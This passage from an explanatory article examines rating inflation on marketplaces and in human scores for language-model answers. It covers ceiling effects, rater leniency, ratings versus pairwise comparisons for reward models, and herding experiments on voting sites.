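Raising β lets bad sellers make more sales but lowers the share of good sellers. Whenever α is below 1, the extra sales by bad sellers add more to the site's revenue than the drop in good sellers takes away. For example, with r = 0.85, c = 0.72 and α = 0.9, raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the share of good sellers from 91% to 88% but raises the share of visits that end in a sale from 91.5% to 91.9%. The average buyer's gain falls by 10%. If β rises above about 0.42, good sellers can no longer compete, buyers lose trust and sales collapse.

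The site has little incentive to mislabel sellers in this example, but doing so would still harm buyers significantly. The incentive can be stronger when accuracy is costly, and for many parameter values the site profits most by spending money to make bad sellers look good. But a site that can set its own commission often earns the most with a high commission and accurate labels, because good sellers have thinner margins and need the labels to stay in business.

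The model leaves out competition between sites and repeat purchases from the same seller. Its labels also don't build on earlier ones, whereas real scores accumulate. It shows that a site can profit from inflation, but not that any site has caused it. *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?* also treats grouping different qualities under five stars as something a platform may choose, and finds that customers lose on average even if they know exactly which qualities the top score includes.

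Some evidence suggests that marketplaces do not inflate ratings deliberately. The labour market introduced private feedback in the hope of getting more candid ratings, and eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Zervas and colleagues cite research showing that buyers who have a bad experience with one eBay seller are less likely to return to the site. A marketplace that wants repeat customers therefore has a reason to expose bad sellers, even though it earns a commission on their sales.

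### When to expect inflation

Several causes of inflation depend on what the rated party can feel or do. Raters inflate scores out of guilt only when a low score would hurt someone, out of fear only when that party can retaliate by complaining, refusing future work or leaving a bad rating in return, and out of gratitude only when that party can do them a favour. Garg and Johari describe sellers who offer discounts in exchange for a review of any kind, and buyers who may feel obliged to repay the discount with praise. Personal contact can strengthen all of these motives.

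Other causes of high scores don't depend on who or what is being rated. Selection requires only that people who buy or respond differ from those who don't, and a platform can profit from inflated scores whatever its customers are rating. Raters can also keep giving five stars for anything acceptable after the original reasons for doing so are gone, and they may carry the habit from one site to another.

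Filippas and colleagues expect less rating inflation where people rate businesses or products. Yelp partly fits that expectation. According to *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters*, the average user rating there is 3.79, and restaurants with more than 200 ratings mostly score between 3.5 and 4.5. Yelp also rewards active reviewers with badges and shows the distribution of each reviewer's scores, which gives people a reason to be discerning. But Wu, Fang and Sun found on Yelp that standards can slip even when people are rating restaurants.

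The table lists the conditions that favour inflation. The first four concern the rated party, and the others can hold even if the thing being rated has no interests.

| Condition | How it raises scores | Marketplace example |
|---|---|---|
| A low score harms the rated party, and raters know it | Raters feel guilty about being honest | Uber drivers can lose access to the app |
| The rater has dealt with the rated party in person | Criticism feels unkind or awkward | Airbnb guests may stay in the host's home |
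| The rated party can retaliate | Raters fear complaints or lost cooperation | A freelancer can refuse further work |
| The rated party can reward praise | Raters return a favour | Sellers offer discounts for reviews |
| Raters gain little from being accurate | Even a weak motive for generosity prevails | An employer may never hire that freelancer again |
| The scale has a fixed top and no clear definitions | The top score comes to mean "acceptable" | Five stars for an ordinary taxi ride |
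| The organisation that runs the ratings profits from high scores | It has less reason to correct them | A site earns commission on bad sellers' sales |

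## Ceiling effects and lenient raters in scores for model answers

Freelancers and drivers can lose work over a bad score. A language model has no income to lose and can't retaliate or return a favour, so people have little reason to overrate its answers out of guilt, fear or gratitude. Scores can still cluster near the top of the scale because annotators have employers to satisfy, some users are polite to chatbots or fond of them, and the answers have improved.

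### Which causes of inflation remain

There is some evidence that people are polite to chatbots. Users of Meta's chatbot, for example, send hearts as they say goodbye. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) also found that phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered an answer's score, after accounting for refusals, length and formatting. People may be kinder to a model that writes like a person, or they may dislike the evasive answers in which such phrases appear.

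Evidence of attachment is weaker. Hearts cluster in companionship chats, where users are most likely to be fond of the chatbot, but those users may also be getting answers that suit them.

An employer's expectations can make annotators more lenient or harsher. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public training set that NVIDIA built with annotators from Scale AI. Quality checks removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with the others, which gives annotators a reason to choose the score they expect from their colleagues. If most answers get the top score, that is the safe choice. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later dataset in the series, reports that annotators could review two answers before finalising their feedback on either, partly to stop them from being too harsh about minor faults.

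Loosely defined scales may also encourage top scores. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to score answers from 1 to 7. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small model that was weak even by 2023 standards, yet people gave many of them a 7. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a 7 to fewer than 5% of the same answers. Without an independent measure of quality, we can't tell whether people were too generous or GPT-3.5 Turbo was too strict.

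Developers who train on scores need them to be accurate, so they have less to gain from inflation than a marketplace that earns commission. Developers who advertise satisfaction scores have more to gain, but having a motive doesn't show that they inflate them.

None of this shows that scores for model answers have risen faster than quality. The study of freelancers could test for this because it had private feedback and written reviews to compare with public scores. The training sets below have no such second measure over time. They do show where scores have reached the top of the scale, which loses information even if every score is deserved.

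### Scores in human-rated training sets

Annotators for HelpSteer2 and its 2023 predecessor, HelpSteer, scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The table shows agreement between annotators as a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Attribute | HelpSteer mean | HelpSteer2 mean | HelpSteer standard deviation | HelpSteer2 standard deviation | HelpSteer2 agreement |
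|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 | 0.98 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Coherence scores show a ceiling effect. On a whole-number scale from 0 to 4, a mean of 3.64 and a standard deviation of 0.65 imply that between 69% and 73% of the answers got a 4. The same calculation for HelpSteer gives between 39% and 49%. Coherence also became a weaker predictor of helpfulness, with their correlation falling from 0.63 to 0.50.

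Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to stronger models, which no longer have difficulty writing coherently. The other attributes support this explanation. More lenient annotators would probably have raised the helpfulness scores too, but these rose by only 0.08 points and became more spread out. The two datasets used different prompts and annotators, so the annotators' standards may still have changed somewhat.

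Agreement on coherence is low partly because of the ceiling. When most answers get the same score, small differences of opinion make up much of the remaining variation. But agreement is equally low on complexity, which has no ceiling, so some attributes are harder to judge.

HelpSteer3 can't be added to this comparison because it replaced the five scores with written feedback. Annotators began each comment by calling the answer not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. A second group edited the answers, but the team left out any that most annotators had called perfectly helpful, since nobody could meaningfully improve them.

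PRISM used a finer scale, on which participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. Scores for the first answers in a conversation were near the middle or slightly above it, and most participants used a wide range. The scores spike at 1, 50 and 100, where people pushed the slider to an end or left it alone. Some people therefore often reach the limits of even a 100-point scale.

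PRISM scores were high and close together in later turns because participants continued only with the model they had scored highest, so both answers in each later turn came from that model. Participants also rated specific qualities, such as how well written the answers were, only for their favourite model, and these ratings bunched near 100. These high scores result from selection within the study and aren't evidence of growing leniency.

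Raters can also avoid the middle of a scale. For *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project that trains models to ask good research questions, annotators scored questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding. When a quarter of the annotation was done, more than 85% of the scores were 1 or 5. The annotators were in effect answering yes or no, so their scores could hardly distinguish a good question from an excellent one.

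Scores in datasets such as UltraFeedback and Nectar should be kept apart from human scores because GPT-4 was the annotator, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer a questionnaire about hateful comments that thousands of people had already answered. The models differed from people in strictness and in how they used the response options. On a question about violence, the models agreed strongly with one another even though they did not use the five options as steps in a consistent order. High agreement among raters, whether models or people, therefore doesn't prove that a scale works.

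### How many ratings a ceiling costs

Suppose that 90% of raters give one answer the top score and 94% give it to another. To detect this difference, a developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

ratings of each answer, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means that the test would find a real difference of this size four times out of five. The result is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0564) / 0.0016, or about 720 ratings of each answer.

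The better answer's odds of a top score are 1.74 times the other's. If stricter raters gave the weaker answer the top score only half the time, the better answer would get it 63.5% of the time at the same odds ratio. About 210 ratings of each answer would then be enough to detect the difference. If more lenient raters gave the top score to the weaker answer 98% of the time and to the better one 98.8% of the time, the developer would need about 3,400 ratings of each. Leniency can therefore make a difference between answers harder to detect, even when it raises both answers' odds of a top score by the same factor.

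HelpSteer2 averages 3.4 annotators per sample, far too few to separate two answers that both get close to full marks. A reward model can combine ratings of thousands of answers that share a feature, such as clear headings, and learn whether that feature helps. It can't do this for a strength that appears in only a handful of answers, particularly if raters already gave those answers full marks.

### Separating quality from leniency

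The simplest model of a score is

score = answer quality + rater leniency + random error.

If the same person scores answers A and B, subtracting one score from the other removes that person's leniency and leaves the difference in quality plus error. When different people score the two answers, the result also includes the difference between their standards.

Raters can differ widely in how leniently they score. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative decisions by teams with and without AI, the strictest of four raters gave an average score of 3.05 and the most lenient gave 5.36. Every rater scored every submission, so these differences cancelled out when the researchers compared teams. If the strictest rater had scored one team and the most lenient had scored another, the second team would have gained about 2.3 points from the choice of rater alone.

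A rater's leniency cancels out of the difference between their scores for two answers, except near the top of the scale. Suppose that two answers deserve 4 and 4.6 on a five-point scale that allows decimals. A rater with no leniency gives them 4 and 4.6. A rater who adds a point would give them 5 and 5.6, but the scale ends at 5, so both get a 5. If half of the raters are lenient in this way and half aren't lenient at all, the average difference shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3. Subtracting each rater's usual score can't restore the lost difference, because the lenient raters gave both answers the same score.

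Asking the lenient rater which answer is better can restore it. Psychologists use the Rasch model to separate the quality of the thing rated from the habits of the rater. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries in the form

log [P(score is c + 1) / P(score is c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c.

θ is the summary's quality and ρ the rater's severity, the opposite of leniency. δ measures how hard it is to score well on the attribute in question, and τ_c how hard it is to move from score c to the next one up.

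On a scale with only two scores, this model leads directly to the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose that one rater scores A and B separately. The odds that only A gets the higher score, rather than only B, are

[odds for A] / [odds for B] = e^(θ_A − θ_B),

because ρ, δ and τ are the same for both answers and cancel. With the shares of 90% and 94% from above, 85% of raters would give both answers the same score. The remaining 15% would favour the better answer by 63.5% to 36.5%. If everyone compared the answers directly and chose with those odds, about 105 comparisons would reveal the difference, instead of 720 ratings of each answer.

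Raters can differ in how widely they spread their scores as well as in how lenient they are. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated an offset for leniency and a stretch for spread for each of 1,394 PRISM participants, pulling uncertain estimates towards the average participant. This reduced the typical error in predicting a participant's scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. The share of pairs in which the reward model ranked the preferred answer higher stayed at 68.3%, because shifting and stretching a person's scores doesn't change their order. Demographic details explained almost none of the differences in how people used the scale, so they could not replace the individual estimates.

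*ReasonEdit* (2026) trains a reward model for critiques of edited images. To correct for differences in how annotators use the 1 to 5 scale, it converts each score into a percentile of that annotator's own scores. A 4 then counts for more from someone who rarely gives one than from someone who often does. The method assumes that annotators saw critiques of similar quality, which random assignment makes likely. It still can't distinguish between two critiques that both got a 5 from the same person.

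Leniency may also change during a shift, for example as an annotator gets tired. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises this possibility and proposes ways to check for it. Adjusting each person's scores by a fixed amount would miss such changes, but comparing two answers directly would cancel them if the person judged both at the same moment.

### What comparisons leave unsolved

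Comparisons still produce poor data when two answers are almost equally good. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, argues that near-ties force annotators to make subjective choices, which add noise. It also argues that even with a tie option, it is hard to define when two videos count as equal. Stronger models probably make near-ties more common, just as they raised coherence scores.

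If annotators break ties at random, the errors cancel in a large dataset, but the reward model learns any habit they use to break them. For example, if annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model scores the longer one log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41 points, higher for its length alone.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for differences. Three to five annotators chose whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other. The team averaged the three choices that agreed most, and 22% of the averages rounded to zero, in effect a tie. It excluded these pairs from training, along with another 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed widely. Weighted kappa rose from 0.49 for the raw choices to 0.88 for the remaining pairs, so the higher figure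 describes a selected set of easier comparisons.

The order of the answers may have influenced some of the forced choices. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Most of that gap came from choices of "slightly better", where a habit of picking the second answer would matter most. But second answers also got higher helpfulness scores more often, so stronger models may have written more of them.

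Leaving out ties loses information even when they are genuine. Suppose 80% of people see no difference between two answers, 12% prefer A and 8% prefer B. Without the ties, A wins 60% of the time and leads by 0.41 points. A would have the same lead if everyone had a preference and 60% chose A, so the reward model's scores don't reflect that most people saw no difference.

Comparisons also don't show whether both answers are good or both are bad. HelpSteer2-Preference let annotators say that neither answer was valid but then excluded those judgments, so the reward model learned nothing from them about prompts where both answers failed. Developers would want to know about those prompts, and low ratings for both answers would have recorded the failure.

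A Bradley-Terry model's scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. The team's best one gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on one set of test answers. A model that predicts helpfulness ratings gives scores from about 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. A developer can use it to remove from a training set every answer that scores below a chosen level.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

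Bansal and colleagues collected two sets of labels on 500 pairs of answers, one with a score from 1 to 7 for each answer and one with a choice of the better answer or a tie. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
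| Second scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods agreed on only 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 33% if the results had been unrelated. Most disagreements involved a tie in one method and a preference in the other. The methods produced opposite preferences in only 14.2% of pairs.

Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. A fourth annotator who compared the same answers as three others matched their majority only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit for some ties. The answers in each pair also came from the same model, so many were probably close in quality. But people also seem to apply different standards when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time. In one case, annotators preferred a dense answer to a dull one, but the dense answer lost many points when annotators scored it by itself.

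HelpSteer2-Preference found much closer agreement, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. Its annotators scored both answers and then immediately compared them, so they had a chance to make their judgments consistent, and the team had filtered out the most disputed tasks. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, a preference that the five-point scale did not capture.

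The choice between rating answers and comparing them also affects which model seems best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, with both kinds of data coming from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers by Alpaca-7B. When people compared the results with those of a stronger model, Alpaca's win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people scored the answers individually, the gains were 5 points with the ratings model and 4.3 with the comparisons model, too close to show which was better. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate how much better the answers would seem to a user who sees only one.

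HelpSteer2-Preference tests the two kinds of label more fairly, because its reward models were trained on human judgments of the same answers. The team tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the better of two answers the higher score.

| Training method | RewardBench | Good answers against great ones |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 |
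| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, with a margin for strength | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Ratings did as well as comparisons, even on tasks that required telling a great answer from a good one, where a ceiling should hurt most. One likely reason is that helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 had no severe ceiling. Its annotators also scored the two answers one after the other, which gave the ratings some of the benefits of a comparison. The result might not hold for an attribute like coherence, or for single ratings from different users. Training on all five attributes gave a score of 92.4, slightly lower than training on helpfulness alone, so the coherence scores, which were bunched near the top of the scale, added nothing useful overall.

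Combining the two kinds of label gave the best result, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. But the differences are small, and RewardBench has since become too easy to distinguish the best reward models from one another.

### Strength of preference and ordinal scores

Developers can keep the strength of a preference in two ways. If m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the margin loss is

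−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m),

and the scaled loss is

−m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The margin loss pushes the chosen answer's lead beyond m points. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a pair m times in the training data. For a "much better" answer that leads by two points, the ordinary loss is 0.13, the margin loss 1.31 and the scaled loss 0.38. The scaled loss worked better in the table above, perhaps because it doesn't assume that "much better" means a fixed number of points. Meta used a margin for Llama 2 but, as Lambert notes, dropped it for Llama 3 because the improvements had diminished.

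Strength labels also bring back differences in how people use a scale. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of over 40,000 comparisons, annotators of general, scientific and coding tasks mostly chose "better", while annotators of multilingual tasks were more cautious and gave scores clustered around zero. The scaled loss would give the cautious group's pairs less weight even if the answers differed just as much.

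Wang and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, but neither fits all the data by itself. The first is that the companies supplying the annotators may have trained them differently, since Scale AI handled the first three categories and a company called Translated handled the fourth. But ratings from Scale AI's annotators had also clustered around zero in HelpSteer2-Preference. The second is that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. The coding prompts came from the same collection, yet annotators had strong preferences on those.

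Developers also differ on ties. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a five-point comparison scale with a tie in the middle, and an early eight-point scale whose even number of options rules out ties. HelpSteer3-Preference also forced a choice, and did not train on pairs whose average rating rounded to zero. It removed every pair for which even one annotator had called both answers invalid.

A reward model that gives ordinal scores can retain how good an answer is in absolute terms, information that comparisons lose. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that scores answers from 1 to 9. To test it, experts chose 100 clearly good answers and 100 clearly bad ones. The basic version generally scored the good answers above 5 and the bad ones below 5. After further tuning, the good answers scored between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3.

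Such a model could recognise that both answers in a pair are bad. But the test used only obvious successes and failures, so a model that gave every good answer a 9 would have passed easily. The test therefore doesn't show whether scores between 7 and 9 can distinguish a good answer from a very good one.

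## How earlier ratings influence later ones

Ordinary rating data can't reveal herding, in which raters follow the scores they see, because a good product will get good ratings early and late even if raters ignore one another. Popular items also tend to appear at the top of a page, where more people see and rate them. Raters may also learn something true about an item from earlier ratings, so following them can be sensible. Researchers have to vary the ratings that people see while keeping the item the same to separate these possibilities.

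### Random first votes on news sites

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested how earlier votes influence later ones on a news site where users vote comments up or down. A comment's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes. Over five months, the researchers gave 4,049 randomly chosen new comments a false up-vote and 1,942 a false down-vote, and left 95,290 alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. Readers then cast more than 300,000 votes on these comments.

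A false up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up. By the end of the study, comments with a false up-vote scored 25% higher on average than untouched ones. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, Aral's own account of the experiment, gives a mean score of 1.9 on the site, so the average gain was only about half a vote. A false up-vote also made a comment 30% more likely to reach the top of the range, a score of 10 or more.

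False down-votes had no lasting effect on the average. Readers who saw one were more likely to vote the comment down, but they were even more likely to vote it up, apparently to correct a score they thought unfair. They did not correct false up-votes this way. Comments with a false up-vote got down-votes about as often as untouched comments did, according to a passage quoted in *Meta*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

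False votes of either kind also led more people to vote. The change in score that a comment can expect from each reader is

t × (2u − 1),

where t is the probability that the reader votes and u is the share of votes that are up-votes. Suppose that u is normally 80%. If a false up-vote raises turnout by 10% and u to 84%, the comment gains 25% more from each reader. If a false down-vote also raises turnout by 10% but lowers u to 77%, the two effects almost cancel out. These figures are invented, but they show how a general habit of voting up can hide the harm that a down-vote does to people's opinions. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, raised a similar point with MIT News when he asked whether the asymmetry was specific to a site with a positive bias. On a site where most votes were negative, extra turnout would lower scores.

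Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team observed the same users many times, so it could check whether false votes changed what people thought or only who voted. The team found that false votes changed the share of up-votes within groups of similar users, and found little evidence that they attracted different types of people. The researchers detected herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or entertainment.

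The site listed comments by time, not score, so a false up-vote could not move a comment to a better position, whereas on Reddit it can. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) cast random votes on about 62,000 Reddit posts and 68,000 comments, and compared them with others they had left alone. A false up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a false down-vote lowered it by 5%. For comments, a false up-vote had no significant effect on the average final score, but a false down-vote lowered it by 37%.

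Readers on Reddit evidently did not offset false down-votes on comments, probably because many never saw the comments. Reddit displays only the top 200 comments by default, so one down-vote may hide a new comment in a long discussion. Glenski and Weninger likewise attribute most of the gain from false up-votes on posts to the posts' better positions. The experiment changed score and position together, so it can't show how much of the effect was herding.

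The result for comments is also less reliable than the result for posts. Each comment had the same chance of receiving an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, but the three groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Random assignment would almost never produce differences that large, so something else must have affected which comments entered the data. The three groups of posts were nearly equal in size.

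### The same songs in separate markets

Observing a single site can't show how popular its items would have become if the first few visitors had been different. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran several versions of the same market at once. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others joined one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song.

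The first experiment arranged the songs in a grid, in a new random order for each person. The second listed them in one column, with the most popular songs at the top for participants who saw download counts. The table gives the results reported in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). The Gini coefficient measures inequality in downloads and would be 0 if every song had the same number. Unpredictability is the average gap between a song's share of downloads in one world and its share in another.

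| | Random grid | Column, popular songs first |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient without counts | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gini coefficient with counts | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Unpredictability without counts | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Unpredictability with counts | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so a song's share in the sorted column differed between worlds by about 60% of the average. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but most songs could end up almost anywhere in the ranking. The grid isolates the effect of the counts, because popular songs had no better position there. The column adds the effect of sorting, and inequality increased three times as much there as in the grid.

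People first pick a song to hear and then decide whether to download it. Krumme and colleagues argue that the download counts affected only the choice of what to hear. In their model, people are more likely to try a song with many downloads but, once they have heard it, are no more likely to download it. The model closely reproduced the inequality and unpredictability of both experiments. This evidence is indirect, since another model might fit as well, but it shows that large differences in popularity can arise even if the counts don't change anyone's opinion of a song.

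### Attention, position and opinion

Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, designed an experiment to separate these effects. They paid people on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk to recommend science stories from a list of 100. One group saw the stories in random order without vote counts. The researchers used this group's choices to estimate each story's appeal r, the chance that someone who looks at the story votes for it, and each position's visibility v, the chance that someone looks there. Without counts, the probability of a vote is r × v.

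The researchers then showed other groups the counts and compared their votes with this prediction. Stories with the highest counts got about twice as many votes, relative to the prediction, as stories with the lowest. By comparison, the top quarter of stories was on average three times as appealing as the bottom quarter, and the top quarter of positions was four times as visible as the bottom quarter. Herding therefore did affect votes, but less than content or position did.

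Some participants clicked through to the full story, which let the researchers observe opinion separately from attention. People voted for 50% of the stories they had opened when counts were hidden and 66% when counts were visible. The same stories got more votes per click when counts were visible, so the increase did not come only from people opening better stories. This result conflicts with Krumme and colleagues' account of the music market, perhaps because the tasks differed. The listeners were choosing songs for themselves, while the crowdworkers were recommending articles to others and may have taken the counts as a guide to what others would want.

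People who saw the counts also finished about 20% sooner. Among those who opened any stories, the average number opened was 2.5 with counts and 4.3 without. The final votes matched the stories' appeal about as well with counts as without, so following the crowd can be a reasonable shortcut for a reader.

It is less helpful to someone who wants to count independent opinions. Suppose that people vote in turn on whether an answer is correct, and that each person's own impression is right 60% of the time. If the first two votes agree, a third voter who reasons correctly will follow them even against their own impression, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later voter will do the same. If the first two disagree, they cancel out and the process starts again. The crowd settles on the right verdict with probability

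0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 69%,

whether ten people vote or ten thousand. If 101 people voted without seeing one another's votes, the majority would be right 98% of the time. Nobody in the first crowd has made a mistake in reasoning, but a developer who treats a unanimous vote as thousands of judgments would be badly overconfident.

### One beer on two rating sites

Experiments with false votes can harm the people whose work receives them, so Lederrey and West (2018), in *When Sheep Shop*, looked for natural experiments instead. They matched beers on the sites BeerAdvocate and RateBeer, which both show a beer's average and its latest ratings to anyone about to rate it. They then selected beers whose first rating was among the top 15% on one site and the bottom 15% on the other. Because the beer is the same on both sites, its quality can't explain a difference in later ratings.

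To make the sites comparable, the researchers expressed each rating in standard deviations from that site's average for the year. The second rating was about half a standard deviation higher on the site with the high first rating. When one of the two first ratings was in the middle range, the second ratings differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Among beers with at least 20 ratings on each site, the long-term averages still differed by 0.28 standard deviations.

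Part of that last figure arises because each beer's average includes its first rating. If first ratings follow a bell curve, the top 15% are on average 3.1 standard deviations above the bottom 15%. In an average of 20 ratings, that gap contributes 0.16 standard deviations. Most of these beers probably had more than 20 ratings, which would make the contribution smaller.

It is harder to rule out that the sites' users had different tastes. If BeerAdvocate's users liked a certain stout more than RateBeer's did, both the first and the later ratings would be higher on BeerAdvocate without any herding. Lederrey and West checked that the high first rating didn't come much more often from one site than the other for common styles or for beers from particular countries. The balance was good in the larger groups, but only about 250 beers had a very high first rating on one site and a very low one on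 the other, too few to check individual styles.

If raters followed the displayed average, the first rating's influence should shrink as more ratings come in. A pull that moved the second rating by 0.5 standard deviations would move the fifth by only about 0.16, but Lederrey and West found that the gap stayed roughly constant over the first five ratings. Raters may give the first review more weight than its share of the average, or part of the gap may come from lasting differences in taste. Herding is still a plausible cause of some of the gap, but half a standard deviation is best read as an upper estimate of its effect.

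Herding also makes it harder to interpret the experiment in which students rated the CD *Mr. A-Z*. The researchers told Aral that the students had not seen earlier ratings. The experiment therefore removed herding as well as acquisition bias and underreporting bias, so any of the three could have contributed to Amazon's higher average.

### When early errors fade

Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, worked out mathematically whether an average recovers from a bad start. In their model, a person who would privately give the rating r sees the current average x and posts

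λx + (1 − λ)r.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily the person is influenced. If λ is unrelated to people's private opinions, herding slows the average down, but it still eventually reaches the true mean μ, however misleading the first ratings were. After 100 ratings, about 1% of an error in the first rating remains in the average if nobody herds, and about 11% if everyone has a λ of 0.5.

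If λ is related to opinion, the average settles at the wrong value even with unlimited ratings:

μ − Cov(λ, r) / (1 − mean of λ).

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive if people with higher opinions are more easily influenced and negative if they are less easily influenced. Suppose 70% of customers would privately give five stars and 30% would give two, so the true mean is 4.1. If satisfied customers have a λ of 0.2 and dissatisfied ones a λ of 0.6, the average settles at 4.47. It is too high because dissatisfied customers rely less on their own experience, which gives their opinions less weight. The relationship between λ and opinion varies between products, so the distortion can also rank a worse product above a better one.

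The first few ratings can permanently affect the average if people defer more to an average that is further from their own opinion, perhaps because they suspect that their experience was unusual. Suppose that half of all raters would give one star and half would give five. Raters whose opinion is within two stars of the average ignore it, and everyone else gives it a weight of 0.8. If the early ratings are high, the average settles at 4.33, because raters who would have given one star give 3.67 instead. It settles at 1.67 if the early ratings are low. Kontalexi and colleagues also found two possible final averages in simulations of 10,000 raters with polarized opinions, where changing only the order of the raters could move the average from one level to the other. If people instead pay less attention to averages far from their own opinion, the average can settle at only one level.

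These results come from a model, and the study did not test which pattern real raters follow. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*, fitted a similar model to real ratings and concluded that herding is stronger on TripAdvisor than on Amazon. Their model assumes that everyone is equally easy to influence at any given time, so it predicts that averages on both sites will eventually be right. Their proof that a limited number of fake ratings can't change the final value depends on the same assumption.

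### Forum votes as training data

Annotators, chatbot users and Arena's voters normally see no earlier scores, so herding of the kind in these experiments can't affect their ratings. It can affect votes on public forums, which were used to train some early reward models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to buy fewer comparisons from annotators, so they trained a reward model first on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and edits to Wikipedia, and then on a smaller set of human comparisons. The first stage, which they called preference model pretraining, helped the reward model learn more from a limited number of comparisons.

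One scoring method for Stack Exchange answers takes the base-2 logarithm of one plus the number of up-votes, rounds it, and adds a point if the asker accepted the answer. Answers with 100 and 120 up-votes both score 7, which removes a small lead that might be due to luck. A large lead remains, whatever caused it, since answers with 10 and 100 up-votes score 3 and 7.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues released in 2023, contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. The comments reply to questions and requests in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. A comment posted early has more time to collect votes, so a higher score might only reflect a head start. The dataset therefore includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later and so had less time.

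This rule removes the advantage of age but not the advantages of position or visible votes. Suppose two comments are equally good, and 5% of the people who see either one vote for it. The earlier comment stays in the middle of the page, where 1,000 people see it, and gets 50 votes. The later one receives a few lucky votes, moves to the top, and gets 75 votes from 1,500 people. The dataset would record a preference for the later comment. Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide comment scores for a while after posting, which MIT Sloan Management Review describes as a measure against bandwagon voting. Hiding scores weakens their influence on later voters, but a comment can still benefit from a higher place on the page.

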